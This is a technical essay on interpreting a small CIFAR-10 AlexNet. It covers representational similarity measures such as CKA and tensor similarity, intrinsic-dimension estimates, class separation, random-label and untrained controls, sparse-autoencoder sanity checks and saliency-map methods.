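$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

CCA with averaged squared correlations uses the same sum but doesn't weight the terms by variance. Kornblith and colleagues defend the weighting by arguing that training is also sensitive to the scale of its inputs, and that networks trained from different starting weights have similar directions of largest variance.

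That makes CKA a sensible summary, but it is a poor way to check for rare features. If a feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength, its variance is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the share of photographs that have it. A feature in 2% of photographs has about a thirteenth of the variance of an equally strong one in 50%. Since CKA multiplies the variances in the two layers, the rare feature contributes about 1/160 as much to the numerator. Two small AlexNets could therefore score close to 1 even if only one of them had learned a rare feature.

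### Matching the layers of ten networks

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten convolutional networks they trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. The networks all had the same simple ten-layer architecture, similar to VGG. For each layer of one network, the researchers looked for the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was at the same depth. They left out the output layer, so random guessing among the other nine would be right about 11% of the time.

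| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression from one layer to the other | 45.4% |
| Numerator of linear CKA alone | 22.2% |
| SVCCA | 9.9% or 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA | 1.4% or 10.6% |

Where there are two figures, the first uses the average correlation and the second the average squared correlation. The CCA methods did little or no better than guessing. The numerator alone also did badly, probably because it is higher for layers with large activations, so dividing by the norms matters a great deal.

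This test shows that CKA can be used to match layers by depth, but not that the matched layers have the same features. Units at the same depth have receptive fields of the same size, which alone could make their layers more similar to each other than to layers at other depths. A layer's best match may also not be very similar to it, so the CKA score is worth reporting alongside the matches.

Kornblith and colleagues also found that wider layers were more similar between networks, and that early layers reached their highest similarity with fewer channels than later ones. Two wide MiniAlexNets may therefore resemble each other more than two small AlexNets do. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 had similar early layers but less similar later ones, as we would expect if early features suit many kinds of photographs and later ones suit particular classes.

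The last hidden layer had 64 units, but two networks shared only about ten directions in it, mostly those with the largest variance. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the shared directions may mainly contain class information.

Within a single network, high similarity between layers can show that the network is deeper than it needs to be. According to the slides for *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, repeating the layers twice raised accuracy from 94.1% to 95.1%, but repeating them four times lowered it to 93.2%. With eight repeats, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, and the accuracy of linear probes stopped rising less than halfway through the network. These later layers resemble the tunnel that Masarczyk and colleagues describe.

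### When CKA misleads

CKA can change even when the network's behaviour doesn't. In the example with frogs and trucks, larger weights in the next layer could compensate exactly for the shrunken colour unit, yet the score rose from 0.71 to almost 1. Researchers have since shown that they can deliberately raise or lower CKA without changing a trained network's behaviour much.

A few unusual photographs can also dominate the score. Suppose two layers have one unit each, and the two units' activations are 1 or −1 and uncorrelated across 9,900 photographs. CKA is then 0. If 100 more photographs, perhaps nearly blank ones, make both units output 10, CKA rises to 0.25, although the units are still uncorrelated on the other 99%. *Transformer-Powered Surrogates Close the ICF Simulation-Experiment Gap with Extremely Limited Data* (2023), which applies CKA to models of nuclear fusion experiments, advises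 caution about small differences in the score because of this sensitivity to outliers.

Using too few photographs inflates the score. If two layers with p units each contained nothing but independent random numbers, their CKA over n photographs would be roughly

$$\frac{p}{n+p}$$

With 10,000 photographs, this inflation would be 0.02 for 192 units and 0.56 for 12,544 units. With 12,544 units and only 1,000 photographs, it would be 0.93. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the inflation is usually smaller. We can measure it by shuffling the rows of one matrix, so that each photograph is paired with the wrong one, and recalculating the score.

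Sampling error is less of a concern. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA hardly varied between random sets of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the same number of images as in the CIFAR-10 test set. A version of CKA that emphasises small distances varied slightly more, even with 30,000 photographs.

Local versions of CKA can find differences that linear CKA misses. For example, two layers may both separate animals from vehicles but differ in which frogs they represent as similar. CKNNA, a local version that *RL's Razor* (2025) describes, includes only pairs of photographs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both layers. Its score still depends on which photographs we choose.

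### Comparing the weights instead

Two networks may agree on every CIFAR-10 photograph and differ on other images. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, propose a measure called tensor similarity, which needs only the weights. It works for multilinear networks, which multiply weighted sums of their inputs together instead of using ReLUs. One such layer computes

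$$D\big((Lx)\odot(Rx)\big)$$

where L, R and D are weight matrices, x is the input with a constant 1 added, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each output is a polynomial in the pixel values. Once we combine equivalent terms, such as x₁x₂ and x₂x₁, two polynomials give the same output for every image only if all their coefficients match.

Tensor similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two networks' coefficients, weighted so that it measures how well their outputs agree on images of Gaussian noise. It is 1 only if one network's outputs are always the same positive multiple of the other's. Reordering a network's units does not change the similarity.

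To test the measure, the researchers trained a network on photographs of house numbers and then added a backdoor. They stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelled those images "9". The network then classified 96% of images with the diamond as "9", while its test accuracy on ordinary images remained at 81%. They compared versions of the network saved before and after adding the backdoor. The table shows how much more similar versions from the same stage were to one another than to versions from the other stage.

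| What they compared | Difference in similarity |
|---|---|
| Outputs for ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, "9" output only | 0.43 |
| Outputs for images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The images with the diamond gave the clearest result, but using them requires already knowing about the diamond. Tensor similarity detected the change without any images.

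We can't apply it to the small AlexNet, because ReLUs and max-pooling aren't polynomials. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction excludes most leading architectures. We could train a multilinear network on CIFAR-10, but its features might differ from the small AlexNet's. I'm unsure how much agreement on Gaussian noise matters for a network that classifies photographs, since two networks could differ greatly on noise and still agree with each other on every photo of a frog.

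### How many dimensions the images fill

A layer's activations for all the photographs form a cloud of points. In the small AlexNet's second hidden layer, the cloud lies in a 192-dimensional space but may fill far fewer dimensions, just as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. The number of dimensions the cloud fills is its intrinsic dimension.

A common estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances T₁ and T₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours:

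$$\hat d=\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{T_2(x_i)}{T_1(x_i)}\right]^{-1}$$

In a space of many dimensions, a point's second-nearest neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than its nearest. The estimate is about 2 dimensions if the second is typically 65% farther away, and about 20 if it is typically 5% farther.

In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues applied this estimator to an AlexNet and several deeper networks trained on ImageNet. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) summarises their results. The estimate rose through the early layers and fell in the later ones, a shape they called a hunchback. In the last hidden layer it was at most a tenth of the number of units, and networks with lower estimates in that layer had higher test accuracy. When some labels were wrong, the estimate fell at first and then rose as the network overfitted.

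Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that the early rise in intrinsic dimension can't be real. Convolutions, ReLUs and pooling can each increase the distance between two points by at most a fixed factor. A function with that property can lower the intrinsic dimension of a cloud of points, for example by flattening a sheet into a line, but it can't raise it. The small AlexNet's response normalisation has the same property, so the proof covers that network too.

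Researchers already knew that these estimators give values that are too low in high dimensions. But the estimates also rise where the true dimension can only fall or stay the same, so Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates don't indicate even the relative dimension of the layers.

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) explains how a false rise in the estimated dimension can occur. If 500 points are scattered over a strip 1,000 units long and 1 unit wide, neighbouring points are about 2 units apart along the strip, so its width hardly affects the distances and the estimate is close to 1. If a layer then shrinks the length to 10 units, neighbours are much closer together than the strip is wide, and the estimate rises to about 2, even though the strip had two dimensions from the start.

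The estimates may therefore reflect how evenly the variance is spread over different directions. Schulte and Rügamer measured this spread by applying the entropy from the class selectivity score to the principal directions' shares of the total variance. In the convolutional networks they tested, including the ImageNet AlexNet, this entropy rose and fell across the layers much as the dimension estimates did. For a small AlexNet, the entropy would be easier to interpret because its exponential gives an effective number of directions, like the count that Bereska and colleagues use for sparse autoencoders. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks share about ten directions in the last hidden layer, which suggests that this number could be low there, but nobody seems to have measured it in a CIFAR-10 AlexNet.

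### How the classes separate

We can measure the separation between two classes along a direction with the Fisher ratio,

$$\frac{(m_1-m_2)^2}{s_1^2+s_2^2}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the class averages and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations within each class. Moving the averages twice as far apart multiplies the ratio by four, and so does halving both standard deviations. Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020), in *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, describe how the ratio rises through the layers of a classifier, and trace the two effects to different operations.

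Taking the absolute values of the responses (rectification) can move the class averages apart. Suppose a filter's responses are 2 or −2 for trucks and 0.5 or −0.5 for frogs, with both signs equally common. Both classes average 0 before rectification, but afterwards trucks average 2 and frogs 0.5. Soft-thresholding moves every value towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero. This removes small fluctuations and so reduces the spread within each class.

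Zarka and colleagues built a network from these two operations. Its spatial filters were fixed wavelets (wave-like patterns of different sizes and angles), and training changed only how the network combined the resulting channels. It matched a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10. So good separation between classes in a small AlexNet wouldn't prove that its first-layer filters had learned anything specific to those classes.

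Classes can separate at different depths. *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models* (2019) reports that training on the true CIFAR-10 labels significantly changed the separation in the third and fourth convolutional layers. The small AlexNet has only two convolutional layers, so its fully connected layers may have to do more of the separation. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* describes a ResNet152 trained on ImageNet in which images form a single dense cluster at layer 34, separate clusters for animals and objects at layer 97, and clusters for individual classes only around layer 140.

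The errors of the VGG network that Hoyt and Owen studied show which CIFAR-10 classes are hardest to separate. The table lists the network's most frequent confusions, out of 1,000 images per class.

| Pair | First mistaken for second | Second mistaken for first |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 88 | 68 |
| Truck, automobile | 26 | 19 |
| Airplane, ship | 36 | 7 |
| Cat, bird | 24 | 11 |
| Airplane, bird | 20 | 13 |

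Confusions between cats and dogs account for almost a quarter of the network's 641 errors. Only 99 errors, or 15%, confuse an animal with a vehicle, while random wrong answers would do so about half the time. The small AlexNet makes about three times as many errors. The same pairs are probably among the hardest for it too, though its smaller size could change their order of difficulty.

Hoyt and Owen also compared automobiles and trucks across the network's layers by finding the direction along which each class's images vary most. The two directions were almost parallel in the first layers and nearly perpendicular by the fifth of the 15 layers, although the classes still overlapped a good deal. Trucks had positive values along the automobile direction in the eighth layer and negative values by the twelfth, because the layers in between had moved the two similar classes apart.

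In the last hidden layers, most pairs of classes were nearly at right angles, consistent with the equal angles predicted by a theory called neural collapse. The theory also predicts that each class eventually shrinks to a compact, roughly spherical cluster, but these clusters were long and narrow and stretched back towards a common centre, where they overlapped.

### What t-SNE and UMAP distort

t-SNE and UMAP are the usual ways to draw these clusters on a page. t-SNE converts the distances between images into probabilities that they are neighbours, then moves points around a plane until their distances give similar probabilities. UMAP links each image to its nearest neighbours and looks for a layout that keeps linked points together. Both mainly preserve which images are close to which.

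Neither reliably preserves the distances between separate clusters. Even if all ten classes were equally far apart, a flat picture would have to show some closer together than others, because at most three points in a plane can be the same distance from one another. Hoyt and Owen add that the random seed can strongly influence where t-SNE puts a well-separated cluster, while the relative position of clusters that touch is likely to be more stable. The fact that cats and dogs stay joined until late in the network is therefore better evidence than, for example, the position of frogs relative to ships.

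Cluster size is also unreliable because both methods adjust to the local density of points, so a tight class and a loose one can look equally large. We should calculate the Fisher ratio from the original activations to find out whether classes tighten from one layer to the next.

Preparing the data for t-SNE can remove information. Hoyt and Owen followed a common practice and first reduced almost every layer to its 50 directions of largest variance. A feature with little variance, like the shrunken colour unit in the earlier example, could be lost at this step even if a probe could decode it perfectly.

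Plotting the images along two principal directions avoids the randomness, and we can add new images without moving the old ones. But the plot depends on which images we use to calculate the directions. When Hoyt and Owen used all ten classes, the four kinds of vehicle overlapped heavily. When they used only the vehicles, the same activations in the later layers formed four long clouds spreading out from a common point.

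## Would the method show the same thing in a network that had learned nothing?

Most of the methods described so far return a result for any network, even one that has learned nothing. The top nine patches for a channel with random weights may all be green, and t-SNE will produce a map of any layer. We can check whether a result reflects learning by applying the same method to networks that haven't learned the classes. Khaitan and Banerjee did this with the small AlexNet.

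### What each control rules out

Suppose we find channels in the small AlexNet's second layer that respond to green patches. If untrained copies of the network have them just as often, training wasn't needed to produce them. If networks trained on random labels have them but untrained ones don't, training produced them without the true labels. We have evidence that they come from learning the classes only if both kinds of network lack them.

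A match with a control doesn't prove that a feature is useless. The trained network may have kept a green channel from its starting weights and come to rely on it. The method may also be too coarse to detect a real difference.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. To avoid similar errors with neural networks, the paper recommends comparing the trained network with many random ones. If k out of B random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

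$$\hat p=\frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

With 20 random networks the lowest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. Running 100 random copies of the small AlexNet would take little compute because they need no training.

This comparison is much stricter than a comparison with guessing. In one of the paper's examples, linear probes predicted whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, a language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The words of a review already contain much of the answer, and random layers preserve some of it. The same could happen with CIFAR-10, where a linear classifier on the raw pixels gets 32% of images right.

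### Both controls on the small AlexNet

Khaitan and Banerjee study the connections between fully connected layers. Unit i in such a layer adds up the products of its weights and the activations it receives, wᵢⱼaⱼ. For a layer with n inputs, they call a product significant if

$$|w_{ij}a_j|>n\sum_k w_{ik}a_k$$

For each class, they calculate the share of images in which each product is significant. If that share is p for frogs and q for trucks, the difference between the two classes at that connection is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

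$$p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The separation is 0 when the shares are equal. Shares of 75% and 38% give about 0.28, and shares of 50% and 42% give about 0.013. The paper also computes an entropy for each class, which is low when a product is significant in nearly all or nearly none of the class's images. The formula for separation adds up all the connections, but the published values are probably averages, since the entropies never exceed 0.69, the maximum for one connection.

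| Network | Images | Separation, last layer | Separation, layer before | Entropy, last layer | Entropy, layer before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | CIFAR-10 | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Random-label | CIFAR-10 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Normally trained | CIFAR-10 | 0.282 | 0.123 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Normally trained | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.193 | 0.087 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Normally trained | Tiny ImageNet | 0.116 | 0.061 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

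After normal training, the average separation between classes was more than 20 times as large as in either control at the last layer, and about six times as large at the layer before it. Separation fell on unfamiliar images, by about a third on CIFAR-10.1 (a newer test set meant to resemble the original) and by 59% on photographs from matching classes in Tiny ImageNet.

### What the measure may be detecting

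When a unit's products have a negative sum, the threshold for significance is also negative, so oddly even a product of zero would be significant. Suppose a unit has three inputs, with products of 2, 1 and −0.5. Their sum is 2.5, so the threshold is 7.5 and none of them is significant. If the products are −2, 1 and 0.5, the sum is −0.5, the threshold is −1.5, and all three are significant. With 192 inputs and a positive sum, products can exceed the threshold only if the sum is very close to zero.

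If the researchers' code follows the printed formula, the measure therefore mostly records whether each unit's weighted sum is negative. One of their ImageNet results is consistent with this. In an untrained vision transformer (a network without the usual convolutional layers), exactly half of the products were significant for every image, as would happen if half of the units always had negative sums.

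At the last layer, the weighted sums are the class scores without their biases. A network that classifies well usually gives negative scores to different classes when shown a frog than when shown a truck. A network that has only memorised random labels can't do this for new photographs, so the separation at the last layer may show little more than test accuracy does. At the layer before, a negative sum usually means the ReLU outputs zero, so separation there would show that classes differ in which of the 192 units they activate. That is more informative about the network's features than separation at the last layer.

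### Other problems with the study

In Khaitan and Banerjee's figures, normal training raises the entropy within each class from 0.18 to 0.42 at the last layer. They say that training lowers it, which they regard as a sign of robustness, but it is lower only in comparison with the random-label network. By this standard, the untrained network would be the most robust of the three. Its entropy may be low simply because its activations are similar for all photographs, so each weighted sum nearly always has the same sign.

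The entropies also contradict the statement that the random-label network is almost identical to the untrained one. The two have the same separation at the last layer, but the random-label network's entropy is almost three times as high.

They also expected normal training to leave fewer significant products. It did in InceptionV3, a larger network trained on ImageNet, but it left more in the last layer of the small AlexNet. In the second-to-last layer, the network trained on random labels had the fewest. They suggest that a network needs an intermediate number, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs testing on other networks.

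The choice of random-label network is another concern. For each kind of training, they analysed the version with the highest validation accuracy. With random labels, validation accuracy stays around chance, so the version they chose could come from almost any point in training, including one before the network had memorised much. They don't report that version's training accuracy or any repeated runs.

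The Tiny ImageNet comparison covers only seven of the ten classes, with no airplanes, horses or ships, so its average comes from different pairs of classes than the CIFAR-10 average. The classes are also loosely matched, as the "truck" images show school buses, bullet trains, tractors and trolleybuses, and the "cat" images include red pandas. Some of the drop in separation may come from these substitutions. Recalculating the CIFAR-10 average for the same seven classes would make the comparison fairer.

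Khaitan and Banerjee conclude that their measure is more useful than three alternatives because it was the only one that consistently increased with normal training. They compared the measures only on ImageNet networks. One alternative was the average distance between the activations of images from different classes. For InceptionV3, this distance was 13.6 without training, 15.7 after normal training and 29.6 after training with random labels, so the random-label network seemed to separate the classes best.

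However, larger activations also produce larger distances. Dividing the distance between classes by the distance within them removes the random-label network's advantage, since all three ratios are then between 1.01 and 1.02. In the other two networks, this ratio increases with training from 1.02 to 1.03 in a ResNet50 and from 1.10 to 1.34 in a vision transformer. The alternative may therefore be better than it appeared in the comparison.

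The study also examines only two layers of the small AlexNet. They contain about 5% of its parameters, and the method doesn't yet apply to convolutional layers.

### What a network learns from random labels

A network trained on random labels still learns from real photographs, which affect its convolutional layers. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) prove in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* that its first-layer filters take on some of the statistics of image patches. The proof assumes that patches follow a normal distribution centred on zero and that the starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction.

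Patches vary more along some directions than others. Suppose two of their principal directions are greenness and a horizontal edge. Under the assumptions of the proof, reversing the edge from light-to-dark to dark-to-light gives an equally likely patch, and because the labels are random, the reversed patch is equally likely to have any label. A trained filter is therefore equally likely to combine green with either kind of edge, so over many filters, the weights for greenness and for the edge are uncorrelated. Since this is true for every pair of principal directions, the filters as a group have the same principal directions as the patches.

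Maennel and colleagues also found this alignment in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with true labels as well as random ones. They explain the result for true labels by noting that a patch a few pixels wide carries little information about the class. That is probably also true of the 5-pixel patches in the small AlexNet's first layer, but less true of the 15-pixel patches in its second, which can contain half of an animal.

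Edges and colour contrasts in the small AlexNet's first-layer filters are therefore weak evidence that it has learned anything about frogs or trucks. We could compare them with filters from networks trained on random labels to see what learning the classes adds. However, single filters may not show the alignment. It wasn't obvious in individual filters in one test, which combined the 5 by 5 filters of 70 networks. The small AlexNet has only 64 filters of 75 weights each, too few to estimate all the principal directions, so we would need to combine several networks here too.

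What a network learns from random labels can also help it learn true ones. Maennel and colleagues trained a VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 25,000 other images with true labels. With suitable settings, it learned the second set faster than a network starting from scratch. Before the second round of training, they rescaled the weights to their original size, because training tends to make weights larger, which can itself speed up later learning.

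In a smaller network, replacing the trained filters with random ones that had the same variances and correlations gave almost the same benefit, so the exact shape of each filter mattered little. In another experiment, starting weights for three convolutional layers were calculated from the images alone, without labels. After 1,000 training steps, test accuracy was 56%, compared with 53% from ordinary starting weights.

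The later layers behave differently. With other settings, training on random labels slowed later learning. Many units in the later layers responded to few new images, and some stopped responding when training on the new labels began. Final accuracy on the true labels was also lower, even when learning was faster. In the small AlexNet, the random-label network may therefore have useful first-layer features but later layers that are worse than randomly initialised ones for recognising new images.

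The random-label network is a good control only if it also trains without random cropping. If two crops of the same frog share a label, even a random one, the network can learn to treat them alike, which teaches it something about objects. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports a large effect from altering images in this way in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100. The network's score was 16.6 before training, 5.0 after training on random labels, and 42.7 after training on random labels with altered copies of the images. Training on true labels with altered copies gave 68.2. Zhang and colleagues used no cropping in their random-label runs, so we should compare those runs with the small AlexNet they trained on true labels without cropping.

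### Comparing layers with those of the controls

Measures of similarity between layers need controls because photographs with similar pixels tend to have similar activations in any network. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a CKA of 0.99 between networks with random weights. The CKA between a trained ResNet and the same ResNet after further training on similar images was lower, at 0.95, although those two should share many learned features.

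Trained and untrained networks can have similar early layers. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) cites a CKA slightly above 0.8 between the first layers of a trained and an untrained ten-layer network on CIFAR-10. A first-layer CKA of 0.85 between two trained small AlexNets would therefore be weak evidence that they had learned the same features. We should also calculate CKA between two untrained copies, and between a trained copy and an untrained one.

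*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) found that networks trained on true labels reached more similar solutions than networks trained on random labels. Two random-label networks were only as similar to each other as to a normally trained network, which suggests that what they share comes mainly from the images and the architecture. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, draw a similar conclusion from their own measure of similarity, describing networks as having one way to learn and many ways to memorise. This agreement is useful because canonical correlation did little better than guessing in Kornblith and colleagues' test of matching layers.

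A network trained on partly shuffled labels is a weaker control. *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (2018) describes 60 networks with 11 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels. The researchers simplified the activations of one layer at a time and measured the effect on accuracy. Networks trained on fully random labels stood out even at an early layer. Networks trained on some true labels followed a pattern similar to that of normal networks up to a middle layer, so a minority of true labels may be enough to teach the early layers much of what they normally learn.

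### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

The directions that a sparse autoencoder finds can be easy to describe even when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. Some of the random versions kept the average and spread of the trained weights, so a difference in the size of the weights couldn't explain the results.

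A separate language model then described what activated each direction and used the description to predict which words in other passages would activate it. In many cases, its predictions scored about as well for random models as for trained ones. The gap was larger in the smallest models, so we can't assume the scores would be as close for the small AlexNet, which is far smaller than any of them.

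One explanation is that random layers preserve features already present in the input. Suppose the input is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where D holds their directions and z their strengths. Multiplying it by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but not the strengths. An autoencoder trained on the outputs of random filters might therefore find a direction for green patches because the photographs contain green patches.

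Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different words activated each direction. This variety increased in later layers of the trained models, while most directions in the random models continued to respond to one word or a few. They conclude only that a good average score isn't enough to identify learned features, not that autoencoders fail to find them.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests the reverse case, in which the network is trained but part of the autoencoder stays random. In language models, autoencoders with random or nearly random directions scored almost as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90). They also came close on two other tests, where full training was still significantly better in about two thirds of the comparisons.

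They also tried a version of this in vision, replacing the weights of autoencoders trained on CLIP with random ones and looking at the images that activated each direction. Some directions from the trained autoencoders were clearer than the random ones in two of the four layers they examined, but many in the other two were ambiguous. They judged this by eye and didn't use an untrained vision network, so the experiment can't show whether an autoencoder would find equally clear directions in such a network.

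We could answer this for the small AlexNet with little computing by training autoencoders on the second convolution of the normal, random-label and untrained versions. We would need to rescale their activations to the same average size. We would also need to check more than whether the top patches for a direction have something in common, because random filters could also pick out patches of nearly the same colour. A direction that picked out wheels of different colours and sizes would be much better evidence that the network had learned about wheels, provided no direction in either control did the same.

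## Which properties of an image does the network rely on?

To find out what the small AlexNet relies on, we have to change the photograph or the network and measure how the class scores change. Saliency maps estimate how much each pixel of one photograph affects the scores. Other tests remove most of the pixels, add patterns too faint for people to see, or suppress fine detail, texture or shape. None of the results below comes from an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 results come mostly from residual and VGG networks, and the results on shape and texture come from networks trained on ImageNet.

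### The gradient of a class score

The simplest saliency map uses the same gradient as activation maximisation, but computes it once for a real photograph instead of climbing it. If S is the score for one class and xᵢ is one colour value of one pixel, then

$$g_i=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i},\qquad S(x+\delta)\approx S(x)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

for a small change δ. If a pixel's blue value has a gradient of 0.5, raising it by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.05. A single backward pass through the small AlexNet gives all 2,352 gradients, three for each pixel of the crop. To draw the map, we can take the largest absolute value of each pixel's three.

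A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input, not how much that input contributes to the output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the gradient with a linear function, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is the two weights. If the weights are 2 and 1 and the inputs are 0.1 and 3, the first input has the larger gradient but contributes only 0.2 to the total, while the second contributes 3. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives these contributions.

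The gradient can miss a property that the network relies on when the score levels off. Suppose the airplane score rises by 1 as the blueness of the sky goes from 0 to 1, then stays level. In a photograph with a blueness of 2, the gradient is zero, although removing all the blue would lower the score by 1. Integrated gradients, a common method, averages the gradient along a straight path from a blank image to the photograph, then multiplies by the difference between the two. Here the average is 0.5 and the difference is 2, which gives the correct answer of 1.

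Which pixels look important also depends on the choice of score. A pixel that raises the airplane and bird scores equally will look important on a map for "airplane", even though it doesn't help separate the two classes. The gradient of the airplane score minus the bird score avoids this because the equal effects cancel.

### Grad-CAM and occlusion

Grad-CAM makes a coarser map from the last convolutional layer. For each channel k, it averages the gradient of the class score over all positions to get a weight αₖ. The map is the weighted sum of the channels' activations Aᵏ, with negative values set to zero:

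$$L_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

In the small AlexNet, the maps after the second pooling step are only 7 by 7 cells. When we enlarge the result to fit the 28-pixel crop, each cell covers a square 4 pixels wide, although its value depends on a patch up to 19 pixels wide. The enlarged map can show that the top left of a photograph matters, but it can't distinguish a wing from the sky around it.

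Averaging the gradient over positions can also remove a channel from the map even though it affects the score. The first fully connected layer has separate weights for every position, so a channel can raise the airplane score in the top half of the image and lower it in the bottom half. If the gradients are 1 in the top half and −1 in the bottom half, they average to zero. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels would fix this.

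Occlusion measures how far the class score falls when we cover part of the image with a grey square. It needs no gradients, and Zeiler and Fergus used it to check their projections. A 5-pixel square has 576 possible positions in the small AlexNet's crop, so a full map takes 576 runs of the network.

An occlusion map measures real changes in the score, but it misses features that can replace each other. If either of two wheels is enough for the network to predict "automobile", covering one has no effect, so neither wheel appears on the map. The covering square also adds four edges, and first-layer filters may respond to them. Filling the square with blurred surroundings would weaken these edges.

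### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

An edge detector can outline a frog without using the network at all, so a saliency map that outlines the frog may not show what the network relies on. Adebayo and colleagues therefore tested whether saliency maps change when the network does. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In the other, they compared a normally trained network with one trained on random labels until it reached at least 95% training accuracy. They used an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

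The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation failed, since its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. This method sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through each ReLU, much as Zeiler and Fergus's projections do. By one measure of structural similarity, however, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's did.

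In the integrated gradients map, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were given random weights, but the signs of the pixel scores no longer agreed with the original map. The outline persists because the method multiplies the gradients by the image. A person looking at the absolute values could easily mistake a randomized network's map for a real explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes what a failed sanity check means, arguing that the outcome depends on the images. If a photograph contains only one object, an accurate map and an edge map may both outline it. The experiments therefore use images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, with one network trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. Like plain gradients, it highlighted the object that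 determined the label and produced maps that differed visibly from those for a random network.

The objection applies to CIFAR-10, where every photograph has one dominant object. We could put two photographs side by side, train one small AlexNet to classify the left object and another to classify the right one, and compare the two networks' maps for the same pair.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomising the weights, and that the outcome depends on how they are randomised. This supports the original conclusion about plain gradients. But passing the check doesn't show that a map is accurate, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

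### Predictions from 5% of the pixels

We can also look for a small set of pixels that is enough by itself for the network to classify the image, instead of scoring pixels. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) does this for a ResNet20, a ResNet18 and a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. The search starts with the whole image. At each step, it tries masking each remaining pixel in turn, then permanently masks the one whose loss reduces the network's confidence least. The pixels that remain longest form the set. For a 32 by 32 image, the full search takes about 525,000 runs of the network.

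Each masked image keeps the last 5% of a photograph's pixels, about 51, with the rest set to the average value. The table shows test accuracy in per cent. The last two columns give results for new networks trained only on masked images.

| Network | Full images | Selected 5% | Random 5% | Trained on selected 5% | Trained on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
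| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

The original networks classified the selected pixels almost as accurately as whole photographs, and on average with slightly more confidence. Four people who tried to classify such images got 19% right.

Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns of CIFAR-10, since networks trained on them did well on new images. This conclusion goes too far, because the search chooses pixels that support the class the first network predicted, so the choice of which 51 to keep can reveal that network's answer. A new network could learn to predict that answer from the positions and colours of the pixels, which would bring its accuracy close to the first network's, as in the table. Random pixels can't reveal the answer in this way, so the accuracy of 50% to 54% in the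 last column is a safer estimate of how much 51 pixels reveal about a class. It is still five times the rate for guessing.

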